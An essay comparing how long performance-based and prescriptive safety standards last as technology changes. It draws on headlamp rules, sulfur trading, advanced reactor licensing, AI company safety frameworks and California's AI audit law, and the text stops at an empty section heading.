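# Performance-based and prescriptive safety standards: which kind lasts when the technology changes

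## The kinds of safety standard and what it means for one to last

A safety standard is a rule about what makes a product, workplace or industrial activity safe enough. Legislatures and government agencies write some standards into law, engineering and trade bodies publish others, and companies sometimes set their own. Standards differ in kind as well as in strictness. Suppose a regulator wants power plants to emit less sulfur. It can order every plant to install a scrubber, a device that removes sulfur from the exhaust gas. Or it can cap sulfur emissions and let each operator decide whether to meet the cap with a scrubber, cleaner coal or a more efficient plant. The scrubber order is a prescriptive standard, which requires a stated method, device or procedure. The cap is a performance-based standard, which requires a stated, checkable result and accepts any method that achieves it.

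Both kinds of standard are old. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, a summary of a workshop of American regulators and academics, trace the performance-based kind to the Code of Hammurabi, under which a builder "must make the walls solid" but could decide how to do it. Modern governments also favour this kind. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) recount in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* that a 1993 executive order told US agencies to specify performance objectives rather than methods, and that every later administration up to the time of writing kept it. One reason people give for the preference is that a rule requiring a result need not become outdated when a particular device does. That may well be right, but people use "performance-based" and "prescriptive" in so many ways that it is hard to say what the claim means without first separating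 those uses.

### Four kinds of rule

The US federal agency that regulates pipelines asked a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to compare prescriptive and performance-based regulation in industries where accidents are rare and disastrous. The committee found the two terms too muddled to use. Its report, the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), replaces them with two separate distinctions.

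One distinction is between rules about means, which command an action, and rules about ends, which require or forbid an outcome. The other is how close a rule comes to the harm people worry about. A rule can target a single contributor to the problem, which the committee calls "micro", or the problem as a whole, which it calls "macro". In American car regulation, the hundreds of federal crash-safety standards are micro, since each covers one factor that may contribute to a death, such as lighting, braking or stability. The same agency's fuel economy rule is macro. It sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and lets the manufacturer decide how to meet it, whether through weight, engine size or aerodynamics.

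Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of standard. An order to install a particular type of valve on a pipeline requires a means aimed at a single cause. This is what most people mean by a prescriptive standard, and an inspector can check it by seeing whether the valve is there. A requirement to demonstrate that everyone in a building can get out within a set time specifies an end, aimed at a single cause of the larger problem of fire deaths. This is a performance-based standard, which an architect might meet with more stairs, wider doors or a smaller building.

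Management requirements, a less familiar kind of rule, prescribe means aimed at the whole problem. The regulator orders a firm to set up and run a safety management program, in which the firm analyses its own risks, chooses controls, writes a plan, trains people in it, audits it and revises it. The rule doesn't specify a device or a level of safety, but the firm can't replace the management system with something it prefers, because such rules, as the committee wrote, "literally tell firms how to manage themselves".

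The last cell covers rules that set ends for the whole problem. The committee's example is the clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act that requires American employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards". This is a general duty, a broad obligation to avoid the harm itself, and authorities enforce it mostly after harm has occurred. Liability for oil spills also belongs here. It doesn't look much like regulation, but the prospect of paying for harm can change behaviour in advance, as when janitors put out wet-floor signs.

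### Why the usual labels mislead

At the committee's hearings, pipeline regulators described their integrity management rule, which makes operators run a program for finding and fixing dangerous defects, as performance-based. The offshore drilling regulator used the same term for its rule on safety management systems. Many committee members mistakenly took this to mean that the rules demanded some safety result, such as fewer ruptures. Both rules were management requirements that did not require operators to achieve a particular safety result.

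The Transportation Research Board committee offered two guesses about why a rule that prescribes actions gets called performance-based. The first is that a management requirement leaves the firm free to choose its equipment, and people associate that freedom with performance-based standards. The second is that "performance" had become a word of praise in American government, so a proposal that used the word presumably stood a better chance. "Prescriptive" meanwhile became a criticism. Some of the people who briefed the committee applied it to any rule that left firms little choice, including limits on results that only one technology could meet.

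The wording matters because the public draws conclusions from it. "Performance-based" suggests that a regulator is holding firms to a measured outcome. Regulators mostly cannot do this for explosions and blowouts, which are so rare that a decade without one proves little and a single disaster does not prove that the rules were bad. A management requirement is a bet that steady attention to risk will lower the odds of an accident, even if nobody can demonstrate the reduction from accident figures. It could be a good bet, but it is different from requiring a measured result. Cary Coglianese, a member of the committee, and Thomas Menzies, who directed the study, complained in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that regulators had for years relied too heavily on such labels.

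### A matter of degree

Even with clearer labels, the line between means and ends is not sharp. In *Wood v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), Patricia Wood, whom a crash had left quadriplegic, argued that the vehicle was defective because it had seat belts but no airbag. The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit observed, in a passage that Montgomery and colleagues quote, that a duty to let drivers see in the dark is not very different from a duty to fit lights.

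The safety standard at issue in the case mixed the two kinds. Congress had authorized performance standards rather than design standards as such, yet one of the three ways manufacturers of this type of vehicle could comply was a list of parts, namely lap and shoulder belts plus a warning system. The other two involved passive protection, which works without the occupant doing anything.

Montgomery and colleagues think the court's remark about lights showed a lack of imagination, since an infrared system might one day be cheaper than headlamps. The two duties coincide only while lamps are the only way to see at night. The court and its critics can both be right, because the lamp rule and the seeing rule may have exactly the same effect when they are drafted and different effects later. Once a second method is available, the lamp rule still requires lamps, while the seeing rule allows the new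 method. The difference may not matter for decades, and a drafter has no reliable way of knowing when it will.

A performance standard is a prescription in effect if only one method can reach the required result and no other is expected. In The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese quote the White House budget office, which called it "misleading and inappropriate" to describe such a rule as a performance standard. A rule that sets how a pump inside an industrial process must perform also gives the plant's owner very little to decide. Even a broad safety target for a nuclear plant can come with prescriptions for how to prove compliance. Coglianese and Nash point out that the operator may have to use a modelling method that the regulator specifies in detail, and may need approval for the model as well.

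Prescriptive rules can also be made more flexible, usually through an equivalence clause, which allows another method if the firm shows that it is at least as safe as the listed one. Many rules specify both a design and a result. For example, the US railroad regulator requires passenger cars to have sections designed to absorb the energy of a collision and sets how much energy those sections must absorb.

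### Vague wording is a separate matter

One of the writers on the Montgomery paper often heard at the Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." The joke works because the instruction names a result but no method, and is also hopelessly vague. A standard can name only a result and still be precise.

Coglianese and Nash use a rule about plants growing beside railroad track to show that performance-based standards vary in how specific they are. One version requires the railroad to control vegetation so that it "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", and another so that it "remains at least three feet away". Both are performance-based because neither tells the railroad whether to mow, spray or pave, but only the second can be checked with a tape measure. Prescriptive rules vary in the same way. "Fit a suitable guard" and "fit a steel guard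 four millimetres thick" both require a guard, but only the second specifies its material and thickness.

A vague rule tends to look durable, and people then credit its durability to the kind of standard it is rather than to its vagueness. The fire-hazard version of the railroad rule will probably outlast every locomotive now running. But somebody has to decide what counts as a fire hazard, and the railroad and the inspector may not discover that they disagree until the inspector tries to impose a fine. By the workshop's account, inspectors used to checklists are uneasy with this discretion, and firms are uneasy that inspectors have it. The three-foot version avoids this disagreement, but three feet is an estimate of a safe distance, and it will be too short if trains start throwing sparks farther.

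The economist David Hemenway, in a scheme that Montgomery and colleagues use, divides a performance standard into three parts: a requirement, which states the aim in words; a criterion, which puts a number on the aim; and a test, which is the procedure for finding out whether a firm meets the number. Vague standards often have only the requirement. Adding the criterion and the test gives people something to check against, but it also adds two more parts that can go out of date.

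Either kind of standard can also be strict or lenient. A regulator that wants to cut a risk by 50 or 90 percent can try to do so by requiring particular technologies or particular results. The Transportation Research Board committee saw no reason to believe that either kind is inherently better at achieving a given reduction.

### What it means for a standard to last

A standard's durability is how long it can go without amendment and still apply to the technology, track the hazard and be checked. The definition rules out amendment because an agency that rewrites its rules every year might protect people very well with rules that would not last two years unamended, and that protection would come from the agency's revisions.

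The belief that performance-based standards last longer rests on a sensible argument and very little data. Participants in the 2002 workshop generally held that such standards can accommodate new technology and new hazards in ways that technology-based rules cannot. Coglianese and Nash then looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other approaches. They searched the literature and asked colleagues and an international mailing list, but found none. Some years later, Bennear and Coglianese wrote in The Regulatory Review that they still knew of no systematic comparison of the costs and benefits of the two kinds of standard on the same problem. It therefore makes sense to consider separately the ways in which a standard can fail to last.

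One question is whether the standard still applies when the technology changes. Suppose a manufacturer builds a lift that climbs by magnets and has no rope. A rule that every lift must hang from a steel rope of a certain thickness would make the new lift illegal, however safe it is. A rule that every lift's steel rope must have a certain thickness would not apply, so the lift would be legal even if it were dangerous. I doubt many drafters choose between those two outcomes on purpose. Rules about results can also stop applying, as when a duty to let the driver see in the dark meets a car without a driver.

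One test of whether a standard has lasted is whether it still tracks the hazard. Many standards measure a proxy, a quantity or feature that stands in for the hazard. Suppose a town caps the weight of powder in a firework because weight has always been a good guide to the size of the blast. If a chemist then invents a powder with five times the energy, the fireworks will still comply, but the blasts will be bigger. AI law also uses a proxy in its compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A standard can stop tracking the hazard even if the technology stays the same. In one of the workshop's examples, engineers had judged a building's fire-suppression equipment adequate for its original use, but the building was then put to a different use or decayed.

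For a standard to last, inspectors must still be able to check compliance after the technology changes. Suppose a factory must keep its emissions of a toxic gas below a certain amount, and inspectors take the reading at its one chimney. The factory then adopts a new process in which the gas seeps out through ten thousand pipe joints. The limit still applies and still covers the right thing, but nobody can take the reading. The performance test, which is the fixed procedure by which inspectors judge compliance, no longer works. Standards for rare catastrophes have this problem from the start, because nobody can measure an accident that has not happened, so the firm has to predict its own performance with a model. One workshop participant worried that this invites "legitimate self-delusion", with firms interpreting their own models more favourably than a disinterested person would. Prescriptive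 standards are easier to check, although an inspector who finds a required valve in place has confirmed only that it is there.

Those three questions are enough for a law, which a government has to amend in public. For a promise that a firm makes on its own account, we also need to ask whether the firm could weaken it without anyone noticing. A chemical company might promise on its website to have outside engineers inspect each new plant before it opens, then a year later change the wording to "each new plant, where appropriate". If the page has no date and no earlier version is available, the company can truthfully say that it follows its published policy, while people who live beside the plant may go on relying on the original promise.

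### Safety frameworks at AI companies

Self-imposed promises like these are central to how AI companies handle the most serious risks. An AI developer's safety framework is a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. In the classic conditional design, the company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. For each threshold, it specifies the safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches it, such as protection against theft of the model or filters against misuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since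 adopted something similar. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as voluntary, but in GovAI's account the frameworks have also served as a foundation for binding law, including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which accompanied version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it was drawing on risk management practices from other high-consequence industries.

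Whether a commitment with a capability threshold is prescriptive or performance-based depends on the safeguard it promises, because the threshold only determines when the commitment starts to bind. For example, "Once a model passes this threshold, we will keep it on machines with no internet connection" is prescriptive, while "Once a model passes this threshold, our security will withstand a month of attempted theft by a hired team" is performance-based.

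The table gives one commitment of each kind. Three are invented and worded about as plainly as their kind allows. The management requirement is real and comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

| | Names the means | Names the end |
|---|---|---|
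| **A single cause** | Prescriptive standard: two employees must approve every copy of the model's weights. (Invented) | Performance-based standard: expert testers with forty hours of access must fail to get usable instructions for a nerve agent out of the model. (Invented) |
| **The whole problem** | Management requirement: produce Risk Reports under set rules on contents, publication and external review. (Anthropic) | General duty: release no model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. (Invented) |

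The rule about copying weights is the easiest of these to check, because an access log is enough. It would become outdated if software agents rather than employees came to do the copying. The testers' rule should continue to apply to any model that answers questions, but it reflects the hazard only as long as forty hours of expert effort resembles what a real attacker can do. A duty to write Risk Reports could survive almost any change in the technology. An outsider can check that the company wrote them and read what the reviewers thought, which is useful but falls well short of showing that the model is safe. The general duty cannot go out of date, but before a disaster there may be no way to tell whether the company is meeting it.

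There is some evidence on quiet weakening. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and the company keeps a public list of them with their dates. As of the May 2026 update, the list offered a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. In those versions it would be hard to hide a change from an attentive reader. The list showed no redline for 2.1, or for the big revisions, 2.0 and 3.0, where a marked-up copy might have been close to unreadable anyway. A reader can find out what the company dropped in those three from its own changelog and announcements, or by comparing each version with the one before it.

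## The case for setting outcomes

Of the four kinds of standard, the performance-based kind has the simplest argument for why it should last. Its drafters specify a result rather than a device, so they don't have to guess what engineers will build. They have to know what harms people, which changes far more slowly. When the US government issued its first reactor licensing rules in 1956, nobody could have listed the coolants that designers would propose seventy years later. But scientists could already study how much radiation harms a person, which does not depend on the coolant.

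A rule that sets a required result covers a new device as soon as somebody builds it. Whether the device is legal depends on whether it achieves that result, so nobody has to amend the rule. New Zealand rewrote its building code around results in the early 1990s, partly in the hope of allowing new methods.

A rule that sets an outcome also gives firms a reason to look for better methods. Montgomery and colleagues argue that firms know their own operations better than regulators do, and that when firms are free to choose their method, competition spreads the better ones. Under a rule that names the device, a firm gains nothing from finding a better method until the regulator changes the rule. The device's makers also have a guaranteed market, so they have reason to oppose that change and to tell the regulator that the alternatives are unsafe.

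Defenders of prescriptive rules can answer that an equivalence clause already lets better methods in. Montgomery and colleagues reply that such clauses leave firms with search costs and uncertainty, and so produce less innovation than a true performance standard would. A firm has to develop the new method before it finds out whether the regulator will accept it. Headlamps, power plants and nuclear reactors each offer some evidence of how much this matters in practice.

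### Headlamps

For more than forty years, American rules on headlamps specified a particular device, the sealed beam. Its filament, reflector and lens form one glass unit, so a driver with a burnt-out lamp replaces the whole unit. A round sealed beam seven inches across became the standard American headlamp in 1940. The federal lighting standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108, kept the sealed beam when it came into force in 1968. Over the years, regulators approved other sizes and shapes one at a time.

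European carmakers fitted lamps with separate bulbs, and from the early 1960s they could use halogen bulbs, which are brighter. Manufacturers that sold cars in both Europe and the United States had to fit different headlamps for the American market. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which writes the American standard, did not allow headlamps with replaceable bulbs until 1983, after a petition from Ford. A rule about how far a driver must be able to see would have allowed them from the start.

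The next delay concerned adaptive driving beams. These headlamps keep the high beam on and use a camera to find other vehicles, then dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle their drivers. Audi was selling them in Europe by 2013, the year Toyota petitioned the American agency to allow them. The agency proposed a rule in 2018, and Congress ordered it to finish the rule in November 2021. The final rule appeared in February 2022, about nine years after the petition.

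This second delay is a problem for the case for setting outcomes, because much of Standard 108 was performance-based by then. It set minimum and maximum brightness at a list of angles and let manufacturers meet those limits however they liked. But the limits were based on the old device, even though the standard didn't name it. There was one set for a lower beam and another for an upper beam, because every car had exactly those two when the drafters wrote the standard. A high beam with a moving dark patch fit neither category.

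The 2022 rule partly fixes this. It adds a track test in which the car drives past fixtures that stand in for other vehicles, while sensors record how much light reaches them. Glare in another driver's eyes is much closer to the harm than brightness at a given angle from the lamp, and the test should work for lamps not yet invented. The agency still applies the old lower-beam figures to the dimmed part of the beam and the upper-beam figures to the rest, so the rule still depends partly on the two-beam design.

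The dates show that the American rules delayed two technologies for years, but not how many crashes, if any, the delays caused. They also suggest that a performance-based standard lasts longer the more directly it measures the harm it is meant to prevent.

### Sulfur from power plants

The United States has tried something close to both ordering scrubbers and capping sulfur. Federal rules of 1979 required new coal-fired plants to remove between 70 and 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide from their exhaust, depending on the coal. Even a plant burning clean coal had to remove a large share, so in practice the rule meant buying a scrubber. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 instead capped total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants across the country, including old ones, issued permits for each ton, and let plants trade them. A plant could now install a scrubber, switch to cleaner coal,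 or buy permits from another plant that had cut its emissions more cheaply.

In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003), the economist David Popp compared what engineers invented before and after the change. He combined American patents on scrubber technology with data on the scrubbers at individual power plants to see whether a larger stock of patented knowledge was associated with scrubbers that removed more sulfur, or only with scrubbers that cost less to run.

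He found that patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to operate but did not make them remove more sulfur. Patents from after 1990 did improve removal. The incentives explain this well. Under the old rule, a plant that already removed 90 percent gained nothing by removing 95, so the only scrubber improvement worth paying for was a cheaper one. Under the 1990 law, each extra ton removed freed a permit that the plant could sell.

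Popp's result is good evidence that the form of a rule affects what gets invented, but it doesn't show that a looser rule produces more invention. Patenting on scrubbers was heavier before 1990, when new plants had little choice but to buy one. The study also doesn't compare a pure prescription with a pure performance standard. The old 90 percent rule set a measurable result, although only one technology could reach it, and the new law combined a cap with a price on every ton. An ordinary limit on each plant's emissions would have had the same weakness as the old rule, because plants that met it would have had no reason to do better. Performance standards therefore reward better methods only up to the required level, and improvement beyond that needs another incentive.

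Much of the reduction involved no invention. Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins, in their 2013 history of the trading program, stress that railroad deregulation had made low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana cheap to ship to distant power plants. The cap gave plants full credit for burning this coal, whereas the 1979 rule had given new plants little. Plants could substitute one method for another without Congress having to foresee it.

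The cap also became outdated for a reason unrelated to devices. Congress had chosen the tonnage mainly to reduce acid rain, but Schmalensee and Stavins recount that most of the benefit turned out to come from fewer deaths due to fine particles in the air, which would have justified a tighter limit. The cap still applied to every plant, and smokestack monitors could still check compliance, but the limit was too high given what people had learned about the hazard.

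### Reactors that do not use water

Every commercial power reactor operating in the United States is a light-water reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water. Designers of other types want to cool the core with molten salt, liquid metal or helium instead. An emergency in a water-cooled reactor often involves losing water, so much of the rulebook concerns keeping the core covered. Some of those rules make no sense for a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in salt.

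The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, reviewed its regulations in a draft white paper to work out which ones apply to reactors that don't use light water. The paper, NRC (2021), was written for discussion and isn't an official position, but it gives unusually detailed evidence of what happens to rules when the technology changes. Some rules no longer applied. The criteria for emergency core cooling systems, for example, cover only light-water reactors. Other rules still applied but, the staff conceded, might "not serve a purpose" for certain designs, so the applicant would have to ask for an exemption.

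Before granting an exemption, the Commission must find that the law authorizes it, that it poses no undue risk to public health and safety, and that it is consistent with the common defense and security. The applicant must also show at least one listed special circumstance. None of these requirements is unreasonable, and the staff expected some requests to be easy. But a designer may need many exemptions, each with its own justification, before learning whether the plant is acceptable.

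The most telling rules in the NRC paper combined results with methods. Their performance standards applied to every reactor design, but their details described conditions or compliance methods specific to water-cooled reactors. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the result and the method were in the same regulation and only the method stopped fitting. Where a rule did not apply to a new design, the staff planned to check that the design still achieved the safety result the rule was meant to secure, if adequate protection required it.

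In 2019, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write a regulatory framework that would not depend on the type of reactor, and gave it until the end of 2027. The 2024 proposal, NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, describes two early drafts. One centred licensing on an analysis of the plant's risks. The other largely kept the existing approach but removed the parts specific to water-cooled reactors. The commissioners dropped the second draft from the proposal and asked for a separate paper on its possible future use.

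The NRC's final rule, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Federal Register entry for *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). It is an optional alternative to the older rules, which remain in force. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that an agency official expects approvals in 18 months or less, at half the application cost or lower. A 2023 agency analysis estimated net savings of $53.6 million to $68.2 million from a single applicant. These figures are all forecasts by the NRC, which wrote the rule. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* supports the rule but identifies open questions about how it will work in practice.

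Part 53 is already changing. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page package that would revise it together with the older rules. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, calling exemptions "inefficient," "not predictable," and "not clear." Nieh hoped to send the commissioners a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that in October the agency finalized another rule amending Part 53, which lets applicants use data from reactors tested in government demonstration programs.

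Both changes come from a presidential order to rewrite the agency's regulations, and neither responds to a reactor that Part 53 couldn't handle. They don't prove that the new framework has failed to last, but they do mean that its durability is untested. The reactor case more firmly supports the claim that rules written around one technology gave trouble to designers of others. Supporting the claim that outcome-based rules last when the technology changes will require a few reactors of different types to go through the new process.

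### Regulatory markets for AI

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version of outcome-setting for AI, published first in 2019 and again in 2023 as *Regulatory Markets*. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and that self-regulation leaves companies answerable to nobody, so they would split the regulator's work in two.

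The government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, if they can show that their methods achieve it. The law requires each AI developer to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete to find methods that work better or cost less, and the government monitors the results and revokes the licences of those that fall short. If the outcome were a maximum rate of serious injuries from home robots, one regulator might inspect the software and another might run the robots in a mock kitchen for a month. The statute would not need to specify either method.

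Setting outcomes in law is attractive because the law can last as the technology changes. Tests of AI models can go out of date within a year, and a legislature can't rewrite a statute that often. A private regulator can change its tests at any time, and has a commercial reason to do so. The legislature needs to amend the statute only if it wants a different outcome.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, partly follows Hadfield and Clark's proposal by leaving the choice of methods to private specialists. It creates "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the state's Government Operations Agency designates as expert in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The agency must also review its own criteria regularly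 and revise them as technology develops.

The statute leaves out most of the rest of Hadfield and Clark's scheme. It sets no safety outcome for those methods to achieve. It also states that developers need not hire a verification organization or undergo an audit, which removes the obligation that would create the market. The agency can suspend or end a designation, and the grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor cybersecurity, but not a record of approving systems that later cause harm. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, failure to deliver the outcome is the main reason for revoking a licence.

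Earlier drafts of the bill came closer to setting an outcome. The first version to deal with AI would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies whose plans ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". Those bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. A certificate would have given the developer a defence against lawsuits, which was later replaced by a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. "Acceptable mitigation" is a vague outcome, but the legal protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. A 2026 version, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have had a state commission publish minimum and advanced safety standards for auditors to apply. The legislature removed the certificates, the presumption and the commission before passing the bill. Under the enacted law, a court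 may treat an audit as relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive.

A smaller amendment shows the same shift. An earlier draft defined a covered audit as one that assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final text, the audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. The audit now mostly covers how the company manages itself instead of how the AI system performs, so it belongs with management requirements. An auditor can do useful work under either definition.

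*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the bill as a "voluntary flexible framework". That is more accurate than the description in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, which reported that SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, were meant to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology. Under these two laws, a company that hires no auditor is still the only judge.

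Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an executive order of 18 September 2026 brought the deadline for the designation criteria forward to 1 May 2027. The order also asked for recommendations by mid-November 2026 on placing verification organizations inside frontier AI companies to check the companies' safety frameworks. If California made those checks compulsory, it would create the demand that private regulators lack, but it would still have to decide what outcome they should secure.

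### Harms that are rare or have never happened

One objection to drawing much from headlamps and sulfur is that both had results that someone could state and measure. An instrument can measure the light reaching a driver's eyes or the sulfur leaving a chimney. Such measurements can still mislead, as they did when carmakers built engines that ran cleanly only during emissions tests. But participants in Coglianese and Nash's workshop said that regulators have only predictions for rare catastrophes.

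Suppose a regulator allows no more than one serious accident in every 10,000 years of reactor operation and wants to confirm this from experience alone. If accidents happen independently at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing none in *n* reactor-years is *e* to the power of −*n*/10,000, which falls below 5 percent only when *n* reaches about 30,000. With 400 reactors running, the regulator would need 75 years without an accident to be reasonably confident that the limit was met, and would have to start a new count for each new design.

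Nuclear regulators rely on probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of smaller failures and estimates the chance of each. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail once in every thousand times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million times. If a flood can disable both pumps, the chance could be much higher. Engineers have decades of records on pumps, valves and floods for water-cooled reactors, but fewer for reactors with a new coolant.

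K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that this kind of assessment is largely complementary under the older reactor rules but central under Part 53. Applicants also propose the risk measures and objectives for their own plants. The new rule can therefore accept designs that the old ones did not anticipate, but the regulator has to place more trust in calculations about machines with little operating history. The evidence a firm needs to comply still depends on old technology, even though the text of the rule no longer does.

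Compliance is even harder to show for the most serious AI harms. No AI system has caused mass casualties, so there is no accident rate to start from. There is also no catalogue of standard parts with known failure rates, and developers replace their leading models too quickly for any one to build up a long record. A legislature could require that a model have less than a one-in-a-million chance of helping someone kill thousands of people. That wording would cover any future design, but nobody could currently show that a model complied.

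This also weakens the case for regulatory markets where the stakes are highest. If the required outcome is "no catastrophe", every private regulator will have a perfect record until a catastrophe happens, so the government will have no results to distinguish careful regulators from lax ones. Developers will have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest or most lenient regulator. Regulatory markets suit AI harms that happen often enough to count, such as privacy leaks, fraud or bad medical advice, because the government could identify a poor regulator from the rate of harm.

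For rare harms, a government can still base a standard on a proxy that testers can check beforehand, such as whether experts can get nerve-agent instructions from a model. The standard will last only as long as the proxy tracks the danger.

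## The case for prescribing methods

An inspector can check whether a firm has taken a particular precaution even when nobody can measure the outcome in advance. Nobody can observe a boiler's yearly chance of exploding, but an inspector can easily test whether its safety valve opens at the right pressure. If experience shows that boilers with working valves rarely burst, a rule requiring such valves provides much of the same protection as a limit on the risk of explosion, and inspectors can enforce it without estimating a probability.

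In *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, written for the British government, Decker (2018) reviewed the research on precise rules and broad goals. With precise rules, a firm knows whether its equipment will be legal before it spends money on it. Enforcement can also be cheaper, because the inspector answers a yes-or-no question instead of investigating each firm afresh. The inspector also has less room to favour one firm over another. If every firm obeys and people still get hurt, the regulator is clearly responsible for writing the wrong rule.

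Some of these advantages come from precision, which a rule can have without naming a method. The rule that keeps plants three feet from a railroad track, for example, is just as easy to check as one that prescribes a method. Prescribing a method matters most when inspectors cannot measure the result at all.

Prescribing methods also helps small firms. Suppose a bakery with six employees buys a dough mixer. If the rule is that the mixer must stop when someone lifts its guard, the owner knows what to buy. If she must instead keep the risk of injury acceptably low, she may need a consultant. Decker reports that under some goal-based regimes small firms did too much or too little, and an industry of compliance consultants grew up around them. This argument is weak for frontier AI, whose developers are a handful of very large companies with their own experts.

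The best-known complaint against detailed rules is that people follow them without thinking. Decker cites the presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which concluded that the regulatory system had created "rule-following automatons". Firms can also look for loopholes, which regulators then add more rules to close. But the most important objection for durability is that prescribed methods go out of date.

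Defenders of prescription can partly answer this objection by pointing out that people tend to notice when a rule doesn't fit new technology. A company with a better device has to ask for a waiver or an amendment, and the request leaves a dated record. Ford's and Toyota's petitions, for example, show how long American headlamp rules held back new lamps. Reactor designers' exemption requests likewise show the regulator which of its rules were written for water-cooled reactors.

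Regulators get warning of a new technology from a prescriptive rule only if the rule forbids everything it does not list. If a rule only sets a thickness for lift ropes, the maker of a ropeless lift never has to ask for approval, so regulators get no warning. A drafter who wants that warning has to accept that the rule will also delay some safe inventions.

### How fast somebody repairs the rule

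A prescriptive rule may not last long without amendment. Its defenders can concede this and ask how much of the time the rule in force fits the technology in use, which also depends on how quickly the rule is amended.

Suppose a rule fits the technology for *T* months on average before a change makes it out of date, and the regulator then takes *L* months on average to amend it. Each cycle averages *T* + *L* months, so in the long run the rule is out of date for a share *L*/(*T* + *L*) of the time. The third column of the table gives this share for illustrative values not drawn from any particular industry.

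| Months the rule fits (*T*) | Months to amend it (*L*) | Share of time out of date | Same, if technology can change again during drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 | 56% | 81% |
| 24 | 6 | 20% | 24% |
| 9 | 30 | 77% | 99% |
| 9 | 6 | 40% | 56% |

The third column assumes that the regulator notices the problem at once and that the amended rule fits when it comes into force, but either assumption could be wrong. With *T* = 24 and *L* = 6, a year's delay in noticing the problem raises the share from 20 to 43 percent.

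The technology can also change again while the regulator is drafting. If changes arrive at random at a constant average rate, the chance that none arrives in *L* months is *e* to the power of −*L*/*T*. With *T* = 9 and *L* = 30, only about 4 percent of amendments would still fit the technology when they arrived. The last column assumes that the regulator starts again each time an amendment arrives out of date. Under that assumption, slow amendment does much more damage than the simple formula implies.

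The formula is too harsh in other ways. It treats a rule as either fitting or not, but a long rule with one obsolete clause may still be almost fully effective. A regulator can also start revising a rule before anything goes wrong. And the formula doesn't distinguish between tightening a rule and loosening it, though an agency that can tighten a rule in six months may be able to loosen it just as quickly.

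Thirty months would be fairly quick for an American agency. Decker quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 1995 description of rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in which drafting, public comment and analysis of the comments take about 40 months in total. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, is slower. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that OSHA's standards between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years to develop and issue, and more than seven years on average. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports a GAO auditor's testimony that a quarter of them took ten years or more. Even by the simple formula, a rule that fits for two years and takes seven to amend is out of date 78 percent of the time.

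Legislatures may be able to shorten the delay by setting deadlines. Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* reports that Congress set deadlines for 9 of the 58 standards the auditors examined, and that OSHA finished those in half the time on average. Congress may have chosen the more urgent or simpler cases, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

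### The boiler code

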